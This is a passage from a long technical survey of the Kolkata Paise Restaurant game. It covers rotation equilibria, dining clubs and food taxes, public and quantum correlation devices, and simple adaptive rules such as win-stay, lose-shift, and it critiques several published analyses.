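If the meals are worth V_1 and V_2, the same calculation gives a threshold of (V_1 − 2V_2)/V_1. *Kolkata Restaurant Problem* (Banerjee, Mitra and Mukherjee, 2017) gives a matching range for the discount factor, from this threshold up to 1, but excludes the threshold itself, where the agent is indifferent. The threshold is low in the example because the agent gains 0.5 today and loses 2.5 tomorrow, when it would have had the better restaurant to itself. If the worse meal were worth only 0.5, the threshold would be 0.8.

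No punishment could lower these thresholds, since an agent who goes to the better restaurant every day always expects at least half of that meal. But the punishment need not be permanent. The agents could both go to the better restaurant for one day and then resume the timetable. The deviator loses the same 2.5, so the threshold is still 0.2. They could also stop the rotation until the deviator has spent its missed day at the worse restaurant, while the other agent has the better one to itself. This also requires a discount factor of 0.2.

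With these utilities, a permanent efficient assignment cannot be sustained, however patient the agents are. The agent with the worse meal would get 2 a day for ever, when it could secure 2.5. Taking turns makes the efficient outcome possible because both agents then average 3.5 a day, so they have something to lose by crowding.

### Longer queues

Banerjee and colleagues designed strategies that sustain the cyclically fair norm as a subgame perfect equilibrium for any utilities that the agents share, but they assume a small number of agents who can all interact. The number of agents matters partly because it affects how long each agent has to wait for a better meal. With two agents, nobody has to wait more than a day.

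In the ten-agent example, the best meal is again worth 10.1 and the other nine are worth 1 each. An agent who was at the best restaurant yesterday has nine days to wait for its next turn. If it goes back today instead of taking its assigned meal, worth 1, it has an even chance of the best meal and expects 5.05. If everyone then crowds into the best restaurant for ever, each agent expects 1.01 a day, and the rotation is stable only if δ is at least about 0.88. With 1,000 agents, a best meal worth 1,001 and other meals worth 1, δ has to be at least about 0.9989. If δ is the chance that the game continues each day, agents need to expect it to last roughly 900 more days.

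The direction of the rotation can matter too. Suppose three agents share meals worth 6, 5 and 2. On a single day, it is an equilibrium for two agents to go to the best restaurant, where they get 3 each on average, and for the third to go to the second best and get 5. If this equilibrium is used as the punishment, the deviator must be one of the two sharing the best restaurant, since getting 5 might reward it. If the agents move down the ranking, as in the planner's queue, an agent at the worst restaurant gets the best meal the next day, and the rotation is an equilibrium for δ above about 0.28. If they move up, that agent has to wait two days for the best meal, and the threshold rises to about 0.33.

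### Whether efficient outcomes break down

Chakrabarti and colleagues are much more pessimistic in the original article on the restaurant problem. They write that an efficient outcome is in general "not individually optimal in this repeated set up". They argue that even if the agents reach one, it breaks down the next day as the better restaurants become overcrowded, so the game has no absorbing state, meaning a state that the agents never leave once they reach it.

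This is hard to reconcile with the proof in the same article's appendix that no agent gains by moving alone from an efficient assignment. The proof's conclusion also holds in the repeated game if the other agents stay where they are.

The breakdown therefore needs an extra assumption about behaviour, such as that agents expect each other to move. With meals worth 3 and 2, let q be the chance that the agent at the better restaurant goes to the worse one tomorrow. The other agent expects 1.5 + 1.5q from the better restaurant and 2 − q from the worse one, so it prefers to move, which ends the assignment, if it believes q is above 0.2.

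Agents might also follow a rule that ignores where the others are. In one rule that Chakrabarti and colleagues simulate, everyone who eats today goes to the best restaurant tomorrow, so an efficient assignment collapses at once. The collapse follows from the rule, not from the payoffs of the game, and the article's general statement should be read as a claim about agents who behave in some such way. *The Saga of KPR* similarly states that agents assigned to lower-ranked restaurants would have an incentive to choose higher-ranked ones. This is correct when the best meal is worth more than twice the worst, but incorrect for an agent who moves alone under the standard condition on utilities.

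### Enforcing turns in a large population

Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that a few agents could use suitable punishments to sustain any efficient assignment. They think this is unrealistic when N is large, because the agents would have to coordinate their actions and no agent could rely on what the others would do.

Accidents strengthen their case. If each of 1,000 agents goes to the wrong restaurant by mistake on one day in a thousand, at least one agent makes this mistake on 63% of days. A threat to crowd for ever after the first deviation would probably take effect within the first few days, even though nobody had deviated on purpose.

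However, the argument concerns punishment, and the agents need none under the article's own condition on utilities. They only have to expect each other to follow the timetable. Where punishment is necessary, even a large population can identify a lone deviator from the public record, because the restaurant assigned to that agent stands empty and the timetable shows whose turn it was. The others can then make that agent repeat its day at the worst restaurant instead of punishing the whole population, though the agent will accept this only if it is patient enough.

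What remains difficult in the standard game is getting started. Without a planner, 1,000 agents have to find 1,000 different places in the timetable.

### A rotation without a planner

Ghosh and colleagues propose a rule that solves this problem without communication. On the first day, agents go wherever they like. After that, an agent who ate moves up one place in the ranking the next day, or goes to the worst restaurant if they ate at the best. An agent who did not eat returns to the same restaurant. Ghosh and colleagues state that the agents reach the cyclically fair norm within N days and then keep to it.

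Each day, exactly one agent moves up from every restaurant with visitors, and at most one arrives from below, so no crowd ever grows. Nobody moves up from an empty restaurant (a gap), so the restaurant above it gains no visitors. If that restaurant had one visitor, it is empty the next day. If it had a crowd, the crowd shrinks by one and the gap disappears. Each gap therefore moves up one place a day until it meets a crowd. Within N − 1 days it would have passed every other restaurant, so by then no crowds or gaps can be left.

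For 1,000 agents, this could take almost three years. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that such rules are useless when N is very large, but most of the improvement comes much sooner. Suppose the agents choose at random on the first day. A restaurant is empty on the second day only if it had at most one visitor on the first and the restaurant below it had none. For large N, the probability of this is (2/e)(1/e), or 0.271. Continuing the calculation gives the share of restaurants that are empty on day m as

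e^(−m) m^m / m!,

as long as m is small compared with N. This happens to be the share of places that random choice leaves unused when each restaurant has m places.

| Day | Utilization |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 72.9% |
| 4 | 80.5% |
| 10 | 87.5% |
| 100 | 96.0% |

By the fourth day, the agents already match the 80% that Ghosh and colleagues report for the best of their rules based on chance.

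Ghosh and colleagues worry that a short-sighted agent would not go to the worst restaurant straight after eating at the best. But once the rotation is running, the agent from the second-best restaurant moves to the best one next. Anyone who stays there has to share and expects u_1/2, which is less than u_N under the standard condition. Even an agent who cares only about tomorrow should therefore leave, provided it realizes that the others will move. The objection applies to an agent who expects everyone else to return to the same restaurant.

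The rule leads to an equilibrium, but agents have reasons to break it before the rotation is complete. An agent that knows the rule and today's crowds can work out which restaurants will be empty tomorrow. If the others follow the rule, it can be certain of a meal by going to one of these restaurants, while the rule would send it back to a crowd. But if many hungry agents do this, they may all choose the same restaurant.

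To address the first worry, Ghosh and colleagues suggest a second rule. An agent who eats at the best restaurant stays there, and any agent who misses a meal goes to the worst. Once every restaurant has one visitor, the agent from the second-best restaurant moves up and joins the one who stayed, so the assignment does not last. From then on, one agent goes hungry on N − 1 of every N days, which is a negligible loss in a large population.

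Ghosh and colleagues wanted experiments done before anyone judged such rules. The early laboratory data in *The Saga of KPR* give little reason to expect that people would find one unaided. Neither experience nor information had a significant effect on utilization. Some participants changed their choices very often, some a few times and some never, but the article does not report that any of them took turns.

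### Favours owed in MAD Chairs

Agents can also work out whose turn it is from a record of who has won. Santos-Lang and Homan (2025), in *MAD Chairs*, study this idea in a game with more agents than chairs, named after musical chairs and mutually assured destruction. Each agent picks a chair and wins only if nobody else picks the same one, as under the none-served rule. With five agents and four chairs, at most three can win, because at least two must pick the same chair.

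The important differences between MAD Chairs and the restaurant game are the none-served rule and the shortage of chairs. Agents who take turns in MAD Chairs must sometimes get nothing, whereas in the restaurant game their worst turn still gets them the worst meal. Santos-Lang and Homan distinguish the games partly by calling the restaurant game constant-sum, meaning that the total payoff is always the same, but the total falls whenever a restaurant stays empty.

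The agents rank each other by favours owed. If one agent wins while another loses, the winner owes the loser a favour, which counts for more if the loser had a good chance of winning according to an estimate of its skill. When the same agents play every round and all have equal estimated chances, this is simply a ranking by past wins. They also rank the chairs by how often agents have picked them. Two strategies use these rankings in opposite ways:

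- **Caste.** The agent who owes most takes the least popular chair, the next takes the second least popular, and so on. Those who owe least all end up at the most popular chair and lose.
- **Turn-taking.** The agent who owes least takes the most popular chair, the next takes the second most popular, and so on. Those who owe most all end up at the least popular chair and lose.

In an example from the paper, a win is worth $10 and the agents have played three rounds. The chairs, from least to most popular, are B, D, C and A.

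| Agent | Won so far | Chair under caste | Chair under turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 | B | B |
| 3 | $20 | D | B |
| 1 | $10 | C | D |
| 2 | $0 | A | C |
| 4 | $0 | A | A |

Three agents win the next round in either case. Under caste, agents 5, 3 and 1 win, then owe even more and keep winning forever. Under turn-taking, agents 1, 2 and 4 win, but the order keeps changing, and each agent wins 60% of the time in the long run.

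Santos-Lang and Homan offer a proof that turn-taking drives out caste if these are the only two strategies and agents switch whenever that improves their total future payoff. The proof shows that the lowest-ranked agent under caste would be better off if everyone took turns, but that agent cannot bring this about alone. In the example, agent 4 goes to chair A under both strategies and meets agent 2 there, so it gains nothing by switching. Santos-Lang and Homan assume that the remaining caste players would follow, which is what they need to prove. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that no agent gains by leaving the caste strategy when everyone else follows it.

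Their remarks on retaliation seem to me a stronger reason to doubt that caste would last.

An agent that is going to lose anyway is no worse off if it follows a winner to its chair and makes it lose too. It can keep doing this until the winner gives way. In the standard restaurant game, an agent that did this would risk its own meal.

The proof also doesn't cover coalitions, although by the paper's figures four agents who excluded the fifth could each win 75% of the time. Santos-Lang and Homan propose tournaments among many strategies but did not run one, so there are no results yet on how turn-taking performs against a wider range of opponents.

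Santos-Lang and Homan gave the five-agent example to five language models and asked each to recommend a chair for every agent, round after round. GPT-4o mini and QwQ-32B-Preview recommended chairs that let fewer agents win than possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed caste, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking proposed a fixed rotation, and DeepSeek-V3 did not give a convincing justification for its proposal. They call these experiments preliminary and do not report the number of trials.

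They count the fixed rotation as a failure, which is harsh if the same agents play every day, since the rotation gives everyone the same share of wins as turn-taking. Their objection is more persuasive when agents come and go. A labourer on a fixed timetable could bring lunch from home whenever his turn came at a bad restaurant, and go out only for the good meals. If the order depended on favours owed, he would have to eat at the bad restaurants when he returned. But tracking favours would require a record of who ate where, and the public record in the standard game shows only how many agents went to each restaurant.

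## Dining clubs and shared signals

A timetable for taking turns has to cover the whole population. In *Stability of Dining Clubs in the Kolkata Paise Problem*, Harlalka, Belmonte and Griffin (2023) consider the case where only some agents coordinate and the rest choose at random. They call the coordinated group a dining club. The club sends each member to a different restaurant, so members never compete with one another, but an outsider may still turn up at a member's restaurant. All meals are equally good, and the original rule for crowds applies.

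### Who eats

Let β be the share of agents in the club, in a large population. Outsiders make up the remaining 1 − β, so each restaurant gets 1 − β outsiders on average, with a Poisson distribution. A member who meets k outsiders has a chance of 1/(k + 1) of eating. Averaged over k, this gives a member's chance of a meal:

p_g = (1 − e^(−(1−β))) / (1 − β).

A restaurant stays empty only if the club sends nobody there, which has probability 1 − β, and no outsider comes either, which has probability e^(−(1−β)). Utilization is therefore

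f = 1 − (1 − β) e^(−(1−β)).

Since f is also the share of all agents who eat, it is the weighted average of the two groups' chances, and an outsider's chance must be

p_n = (f − βp_g) / (1 − β).

| Share in the club | Members who eat | Outsiders who eat | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 25% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| 50% | 78.7% | 60.7% | 69.7% |
| 75% | 88.5% | 56.7% | 80.5% |
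| 90% | 95.2% | 53.1% | 91.0% |

The club slightly lowers an outsider's chance of being served. An outsider still meets one other agent on average, but it is less likely to have a restaurant to itself because the members are spread out evenly.

A small club hardly affects utilization because it prevents only collisions between its own members, and the number of pairs of members grows with the square of the club's size. A club with a quarter of the population raises utilization by only 1.4 percentage points, and nearly three quarters of the agents have to join before 80% of all agents eat.

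Some of the remaining waste occurs because outsiders do not know where the club is eating. If the club posted its list each morning, outsiders would do best to avoid those restaurants, where they would have at most an even chance of eating. If they chose at random among the other restaurants, 63% of outsiders would eat, as would every member. With half the population in the club, utilization would rise from 70% to 82%, and both groups would gain.

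### Why everyone joins

To find out whether a club grows, Harlalka and colleagues use the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. It makes a group's share grow in proportion to how far its average payoff exceeds that of the whole population:

dβ/dt = β(p_g − f) = β(1 − β)(p_g − p_n).

In biology the better-fed group has more offspring. Among labourers, one can suppose that agents now and then copy somebody who eats more often.

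Members always eat more often than outsiders, because both run the same risk of meeting outsiders but only an outsider can also meet a member. The direction of change depends only on which group eats more often, so the club grows from any starting share above zero until it includes everyone. Joining is also what biologists call an evolutionarily stable strategy, because once everyone has joined, a few agents who leave do worse than those who stay. A lone outsider would always find a member at its restaurant and would eat half the time.

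A club grows slowly at first, however. When it has 1% of the population, its members eat on 63.5% of days and the average agent on 63.2%, a difference that would take a labourer many years to notice. Relative to its size, a club with half the population grows about 34 times as fast.

A club that includes every agent assigns them to restaurants efficiently, but it needs an organizer who can direct the whole population. It resembles the planner's queue in this respect. Chakrabarti and colleagues reject that queue in their 2022 review because it leaves no room for individual choice. The club avoids that objection because agents choose to join in order to eat more often.

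### The food tax

Members who lose a draw to an outsider go hungry even though they followed instructions. Harlalka and colleagues let the club insure them. Each member who gets a meal puts a fraction κ of it into a shared pot, and the hungry members divide the pot equally. For every member there is κp_g in the pot and a fraction 1 − p_g of a hungry member, so each hungry member gets κp_g/(1 − p_g). Setting this equal to the 1 − κ that a successful member keeps gives the tax rate at which all members eat the same amount:

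κ* = 1 − p_g.

When half the population is in the club, the rate is 21%, and every member eats 79% of a meal every day. As the club grows, a smaller share of its members go hungry and the rate falls towards zero.

The tax moves food between members without changing their average, so the replicator equation stays the same and the club still grows to include everyone. The model measures payoff only by the amount of food, so the insurance has no value to members. Real labourers might well value it, since four fifths of a lunch every day is easier to work on than a full lunch on four days out of five.

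### Freeloaders

The pot also attracts outsiders. Suppose that a fraction φ of the hungry outsiders pose as members and take a share, while the club keeps its tax at 1 − p_g. Each person who eats from the pot then gets

κβp_g / [β(1 − p_g) + φ(1 − β)(1 − p_n)].

Suppose every hungry outsider freeloads (φ = 1). If half the population is in the club, hungry outsiders outnumber hungry members by almost two to one, so most of the pot goes to outsiders. Members average 0.68 of a meal and outsiders 0.72, and the club shrinks. If 60% of the population is in the club, there are fewer outsiders and more contributors. Members then average 0.74 and outsiders 0.73, so the club grows. Harlalka and colleagues put the dividing line at a share of about 0.577, above which the club grows to include everyone and below which it collapses.

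The threshold is lower when fewer outsiders freeload. By the same equations, it is about 25% if one in ten hungry outsiders does so. But it never disappears as long as some fraction of them freeload, because in a very small club these freeloaders far outnumber the hungry members and take nearly all the food in the pot.

The pot, not the coordination, causes the collapse. Without a pot there is nothing to steal, and the club grows whatever its starting size. Since the pot doesn't raise the members' average, a new club could start without one and add it once most of the population had joined.

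Harlalka and colleagues also let the number of freeloaders evolve, with separate shares for members, freeloaders and honest outsiders. Freeloaders always do better than honest outsiders while there is a pot, so at first the club and the freeloaders can both grow as the share of honest outsiders shrinks. Later, either everyone joins the club, leaving nobody to freeload, or the club dies out. They describe a population made up entirely of freeloaders as the stable result of a collapse. But under their equations, any mixture of freeloaders and honest outsiders can persist once the club has gone, because without a pot they all eat equally often.

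### Two clubs

More than one club can form. The 2023 article includes simulations of 100 agents split among two clubs and a group of outsiders. Agents meet in pairs, and the one less likely to eat joins the other's group. When the clubs charged a tax of 5 to 15% for their own upkeep and shared none of it, almost every run ended with one group dominant, and a higher tax let the outsiders win from more starting points.

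Harlalka and Griffin later made agents less willing to switch groups. An agent switches only if the chance of eating is higher in the other group by at least a tolerance τ, which might reflect loyalty or the trouble of moving. Harlalka and Griffin focus on the case of two clubs that together include every agent.

Let the clubs have shares β_1 and β_2 = 1 − β_1. A member of the first club finds a member of the second at its restaurant with probability β_2, and then has an even chance of the meal. It therefore eats with probability 1 − β_2/2. The gap between the two clubs' chances is

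(1 − β_2/2) − (1 − β_1/2) = β_1 − 1/2.

The larger club is the better one to belong to, and it absorbs the other if its share is at least 1/2 + τ. With a tolerance of 0.1, it needs 60% of the population. If neither club is that large, nobody moves. (Harlalka and Griffin write that a club below 1/2 + τ declines, but their equation makes it decline only at 1/2 − τ or less.)

Two clubs of equal size can therefore last for ever in an infinite population, but they leave considerable capacity unused. Each restaurant gets no diner from either club with probability 1/4, so utilization is 75%, the same as for two agents who choose at random between two restaurants. More generally, M equal clubs that do not coordinate with each other have the same utilization as M agents choosing at random among M restaurants, 1 − (1 − 1/M)^M. With ten clubs, utilization is only slightly higher than with no clubs at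 all.

In a finite population, chance can break the tie. Harlalka and Griffin simulated 100 and 200 agents, divided equally between two clubs. Each agent estimated its chance of eating from its own record over 100 days. Pairs drawn at random then compared records, and an agent whose record was worse by more than the tolerance τ joined the other's club. One club usually took over within 100 such rounds when τ was below about 0.185, but the population stayed mixed when τ was higher.

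At first, agents who switch are mistaking luck for a real advantage. Everyone eats on 75% of days on average, but the difference between two 100-day records has a standard deviation of about 0.06. A difference of 0.185 is three times that, which is rare, but a few occur among thousands of comparisons. Once some agents have moved, the larger club really is better and attracts more agents. The figure of 0.185 is therefore specific to this set-up and would be lower if agents kept longer records. Finding it took 100 rounds of 100 days, equivalent to about 27 years.

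Sharing food makes the takeover less likely. If each club divides its meals equally among its members, they all have the same record, and lucky individuals no longer stand out. The clubs then stay mixed at much lower tolerances. When only one club shares, it wins slightly more often than its rival for tolerances between about 0.12 and 0.14. Harlalka and Griffin have no full explanation for this result. Freeloading cancels the benefit. At small tolerances, the sharing club loses more often than it wins, even if hungry members of the other club take its food only 2.5% of the time.

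### A public draw

Agents can also coordinate through a signal that everyone can see. Each agent has a different number from 1 to N, and every morning all agents see the same number s, drawn at random from the same range. Agent i goes to restaurant i + s, starting again from 1 after N. Every agent is then at a different restaurant, so utilization is 1, and each agent has the same chance of every rank.

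This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, a concept the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device draws an outcome at random and recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation if the others follow theirs. Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, explain its appeal with the example of two agents who want to use one radio channel. The pure equilibria are efficient but unfair, because one agent always gets the channel, and the mixed equilibrium is fair but inefficient. A coin toss that decides who transmits is fair and efficient.

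The restaurant game with meals worth 3 and 2 works the same way. The draw gives each agent an expected 2.5, compared with 1.8 in the mixed equilibrium. But with meals worth 5 and 2, no signal can keep self-interested agents apart on a single day, because the one sent to the worse restaurant would rather share the better one.

Agents with different numbers could all eat without a draw if each went to the restaurant with its own number every day. The draw only spreads the better meals among them, as a rotation would. Without numbers, identical agents who see the same signal and apply the same rule to it all choose with the same probabilities, so at most about 63% of a large population eats.

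Cigler and Faltings show how identical agents can acquire different roles. Their agents all observe a signal unrelated to the game, such as the decimals of a share price, and keep a separate choice of channel for each value of the signal. An agent that transmits successfully keeps its choice for that value. After a collision, it gives up the channel with some probability, and silent agents look for free channels. The agents settle on an efficient assignment for every value, in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of agents and channels. Different values lead to different assignments, so the outcome becomes fairer as the number of values increases. Their game has at least as many agents as channels, so the signal determines who gets nothing, whereas in the standard restaurant game it would only have to determine who gets which meal.

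### Entangled particles

Sharif and Heydari's quantum version of the game also relies on a shared source of randomness. Under the none-served rule, it raises the expected payoff of three agents at three restaurants from 4/9 to 6/9.

Before the game, a referee prepares three particles called qutrits and gives one to each agent. When an agent measures its qutrit, it gets 0, 1 or 2 and goes to the restaurant with that number. The particles are entangled, which means that one cannot describe each particle's state separately. Each agent performs the same operation on its own particle before measuring it. Without this step, all three would get the same result and nobody would eat. The operation cancels out the outcomes in which exactly two results match, much as two waves can cancel where they meet, and leaves nine equally likely outcomes. All three results differ in six of these, so everyone eats,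 which accounts for the 6/9, and all three are the same in the rest.

The 4/9 is the payoff of agents who randomize independently, though Sharif and Heydari attribute it to "the best classical strategy". The quantum agents each receive something from the same referee, so a fair comparison would let the referee help the classical agents too.

A referee could match this result without quantum equipment. In all nine outcomes, the three numbers add up to a multiple of three, so the referee could draw two of them at random, choose the third to make the total right, and hand each agent one number in a sealed envelope. An agent that finds a 0 knows that the others are either both at restaurant 0 or at restaurants 1 and 2. It eats with probability 2/3 if it goes to restaurant 0 and 1/3 if it goes elsewhere, so following the number is its best choice.

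A referee can do better than the entangled particles by shuffling three cards numbered 0, 1 and 2 and giving one to each agent in an envelope. All three agents then eat, and each gets a payoff of 1. They don't need names, because each gets a different card. With the entangled particles, the agents get a third fewer meals.

Sharif and Heydari (2012), in *An introduction to multi-player, multi-choice quantum games*, present entanglement as a way for players to "synchronize their behavior without any additional communication", which the cards also allow. Their original article mentions another entangled state that would give every agent a payoff of 1 without any operation. They set it aside as uninteresting because the outcome would resemble a game with unrestricted communication, although dealing the cards involves no communication between agents either.

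*Many-player entangled state solutions in game theory problems* (Yarlagadda, 2009) uses a state of this second kind for any number of agents, under the original rule. The particles are electrons in a strong magnetic field, no two of which have the same angular momentum. Each agent measures one electron and goes to the restaurant with the matching number. Utilization is 1, and every agent has the same chance of every rank. Yarlagadda acknowledges that nobody has shown that the correlations in this state would survive over long distances and times. Dealing each agent one card from a shuffled deck of N numbered cards would give the same result without this difficulty.

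Yarlagadda also argues that the state gives the best equilibrium when the restaurants differ in quality. In the two-agent proof, an agent's only choice is whether to swap the restaurants, and it must choose before it sees its measurement result. A real agent could measure first and then ignore the result. If the meals are worth 5 and 2, an agent sent to the worse restaurant would go to the better one instead, because an even chance of the better meal is worth 2.5. It would do the same after a public draw. The argument therefore needs the usual condition that the worst meal be worth more than half the best.

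*Quantum Correlated Equilibria in Classical Complete Information Games* (Deckelbaum, 2011) proves a general theorem about games in which everyone knows the payoffs and chooses once, at the same time. Any equilibrium that players can reach with entangled particles, they can also reach with private classical recommendations, such as cards. In the proof, a mediator draws the measurement results in advance and tells each player its own. If a player could gain by ignoring this advice, it could have gained in the same way by ignoring its measurement, so the quantum strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

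Classical recommendations can sustain some equilibria that entangled particles cannot. Deckelbaum's example is the two-agent restaurant game with equal meals under the none-served rule. With classical recommendations, there is an equilibrium in which the agents go to different restaurants two thirds of the time and otherwise meet at the second one. Entangled particles can't sustain it because an agent can do more with a particle than read a recommendation from it, and some of those operations would increase the agent's payoff. This doesn't hurt the agents, because both methods can also send them to different restaurants every time. Deckelbaum studied entanglement because it could replace a mediator whom the players would otherwise have to trust.

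Brunner and Linden (2012), in *Bell nonlocality and Bayesian game theory*, show that entanglement can raise payoffs above what any classical advice can achieve when players have private information. *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information* (2016) also finds games of this type in which quantum effects raise welfare, and cites a proof that they cannot do so when all information is public. In the standard restaurant game, everybody knows the ranking, so quantum effects cannot raise welfare. If agents' tastes were private, the game would meet the private-information condition, though that would not guarantee a benefit.

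## Rules based on an agent's own result the day before

Dining clubs and public draws need somebody to set them up, but most research on the repeated game concerns agents who act alone and respond to what happened to them the day before, especially whether they ate. With some of the rules they follow, nearly everyone eats within a week, while with others the agents do worse than if they chose at random.

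### One rule for everyone

In the original article, Chakrabarti and colleagues give every agent the same simple rule, let the number of agents grow without limit, and calculate the long-run average utilization. They do not solve for an equilibrium of the repeated game, because they think the past behavior of the population as a whole is what matters to an agent when the population is large.

A large population makes the calculation easy, because chance variations average out. Researchers write tomorrow's utilization as a function of today's and look for the fixed point, where the two are equal. When the algebra is too hard, they simulate the game. Chakrabarti and colleagues note in their 2022 review that there are few rigorous results and that most of the interesting findings come from simulations.

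This method shows what a population achieves if everyone follows a given rule, but not whether anyone would want to follow it. The original article places itself in Arthur's tradition of inductive reasoning, but Arthur's agents dropped a rule of thumb when another had predicted better, while these agents keep theirs however badly it works. The article states that it does not aim to find rules that agents would keep if they could switch in this way.

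Low utilization under simple rules also does not limit what rational agents could achieve. Rajpal and Dhar (2018), in *Achieving perfect coordination amongst agents in the co-action minority game*, study a variant of the minority game in which rational agents reach the highest possible payoff using only public information. The agents do this by settling into a cycle after a time proportional to N. Challet and Zhang's agents, which use fixed tables, always fall somewhat short of that payoff.

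One can test whether a rule would last by letting a single agent break it and comparing payoffs. The results differ greatly among the rules below.

### Chasing the best restaurant

Suppose that every agent who eats today goes to the best restaurant tomorrow, and that the others choose at random among the remaining N − 1. If a share f of the agents ate today, all of them meet at the best restaurant tomorrow, where only one can eat. In a large population that one meal hardly counts. The other 1 − f agents spread over nearly all the restaurants, so each restaurant gets an average of 1 − f visitors and stays empty with probability e^(−(1−f)). In the long run, therefore,

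f = 1 − e^(−(1−f)),

which gives f ≈ 0.43. If the agents choose at random on the first day, utilization goes from 63% to 31%, then to 50% and 39%, and settles at 43% after a few more swings. Simulations with 1,000 agents by Chakrabarti and colleagues gave the same average.

Random choice does better because it spreads all the agents across the restaurants. Under this rule, 43% of the agents go to the same restaurant, where almost none of them can eat. Agents go there after eating the day before, so the more agents eat today, the fewer are left to fill the other restaurants tomorrow.

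A self-interested agent would not keep to this rule. With 1,000 agents, about 433 go to the best restaurant on a typical day, and each of them has a 1 in 433 chance of eating. An agent who instead picked another restaurant at random would eat with probability 0.76. Even the worst meal is worth more than half as much as the best, so that agent's expected payoff would be more than a hundred times higher. The figure of 0.43 therefore holds only if agents follow the rule against their own interest.

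In another version, agents move up the ranking gradually. An agent who eats at restaurant k chooses at random the next day among the restaurants ranked above k. An agent who goes to k and doesn't get a meal chooses at random among k and the restaurants ranked below it. Chakrabarti and colleagues give a utilization f of about 0.5, again worse than random choice. They argue that the reverse rule, under which agents move down after eating and up after going hungry, is the same problem, so f must equal 1 − f.

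That argument is doubtful because eating and going hungry are not symmetric. At every restaurant with visitors, exactly one agent eats, however many go hungry. Taken literally, the rule also traps agents at the lowest-ranked restaurant. An agent who goes hungry there has no worse restaurant to choose from, so it must return every day until it wins a draw. Only one agent a day gets out, so a long queue builds up. A rough calculation for 1,000 agents, which treats arrivals at each restaurant as independent, gives a utilization of about 0.45, with about 300 agents stuck in that queue. The approximation may change the exact figure, but not the direction of the effect.

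### Coming back for a second meal

Agents do better if they return to a restaurant where they have eaten. In another rule from the original article, an agent who eats goes back to the same restaurant the next day, then competes for the best restaurant the day after. An agent who goes hungry next tries a restaurant that was empty. A returning agent is sure to eat again, because the hungry agents all go elsewhere.

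Let c stand for 1 − 1/e, or 0.632, the utilization under random choice. Let x be the share of agents who win a meal at a new restaurant on a given day. In the long run, an equal share x are back for their second meal. Chakrabarti and colleagues assume that the remaining 1 − x agents choose at random among the 1 − x restaurants without a returning customer, so that

x = c(1 − x).

This gives x ≈ 0.387. Utilization is 2x, or about 0.77, which is well above random choice.

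The equation does not quite fit the rule. Under the rule, agents who have just had their second meal all go to the best restaurant, where only one of them eats. That leaves only 1 − 2x agents to search among the 1 − 2x restaurants that were empty the day before. The equation becomes x = c(1 − 2x), and utilization is only 0.56. The article reports that its simulation matched 0.77, so the simulated agents presumably chose at random after their second meal instead of all going to the best restaurant.

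The same reasoning covers agents who return several times before they move on:

| Times an agent returns | Then chooses at random | Then tries the best restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 39% |
| 1 | 77% | 56% |
| 2 | 84% | 65% |
| 5 | 91% | 79% |
| 10 | 95% | 87% |

Repetition raises utilization in both columns, and trying to eat at the best restaurant lowers it. Agents who try for the best restaurant have to return twice between attempts to do even slightly better than random choice. This fits a remark by Ghosh and colleagues that some "naive" strategies lead to much better utilization than some "smarter" ones.

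### Win-stay, lose-shift

In the last rule of this progression, agents who ate always return to the same restaurant, and those who went hungry choose at random among the restaurants that were empty. Biologists call this win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy Nowak and Sigmund made famous in 1993 in work on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Chakrabarti and colleagues note in a remark that it leads to an absorbing state in which everyone eats, at least if all restaurants are identical. The distributed game of Kastampolidou and colleagues reduces to the same rule when agents can make only one stop a day.

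The agents spread out quickly. There are always as many hungry agents as empty restaurants, so each day repeats the original game on a smaller scale, and the number of hungry agents falls by a factor of about e. Out of 1,000 agents, about 368 go hungry on the first day, 135 on the second, 50 on the third, 18 on the fourth and 7 on the fifth.

Since it takes ln N divisions by e to bring N down to 1, full utilization should take roughly ln N days. One can calculate the average exactly. With two agents, both eat on the first day half the time. Otherwise the loser takes the one empty restaurant on the second day, so the average is 1.5 days. With three agents, one is left over with probability 2/3 and two are left over with probability 1/9, so the average is

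1 + 2/3 × 1 + 1/9 × 1.5 = 11/6 days.

These are the first terms of a pattern that holds for any N. The average number of days until everyone eats is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N,

or about ln N + 0.58 for large N. (The proof is by induction: if one adds up this series for the number of agents who are still looking for a place, the sum falls by exactly 1 a day on average.) A thousand agents need about 7.5 days, a million need 14.4, and a billion need 21.3. Even with the worst possible luck it cannot take more than N days, because at least one more agent finds a place every day.

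The rule does not use the ranking, so the agents spread out just as fast when some restaurants are better than others. However, the ranking affects whether they are content to stay.

### Searching without a record

Hungry agents can follow this rule only if they know which restaurants were empty. The public record in the standard game shows them this, but a labourer who walked to one restaurant and found the food gone would learn little about the others.

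Suppose a hungry agent knows only its own result and picks any other restaurant at random. If it picks one with a regular customer and wins the draw, the regular has to start searching, and the number of hungry agents stays the same. That number falls only when someone picks an empty restaurant. The share of empty restaurants therefore shrinks from v to v e^(−v) each day, the same reduction as from one extra stop when agents make several stops a day without knowing which restaurants are full.

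| Day | Agents who eat, if the hungry know which restaurants were empty | Agents who eat, if they know only their own result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 86% | 75% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 86% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 92% |

The first few days are not so bad, but the last few agents take very long to find a place. When k agents are hungry, there are k empty restaurants among N, and each agent has a chance of about k/N of finding one. On average, only k²/N of them succeed each day. Adding up the waiting times gives

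N (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 1.64N days

until everyone eats. For 1,000 agents, that is about four and a half years, compared with a week for agents who can see the record. The very last agent accounts for about three fifths of the wait.

In *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence*, Biswas, Sinha and Chakrabarti (2023) simulated a similar rule, in which an agent who ate always returns and those who lost the draw sometimes return too. They report that full utilization takes about eN days for N agents, or 2,700 days for 1,000 agents. In a run with 50 agents, even the unluckiest had eaten on about 85% of days by the time everyone was eating, because regular customers sometimes lost their places to agents who had gone hungry.

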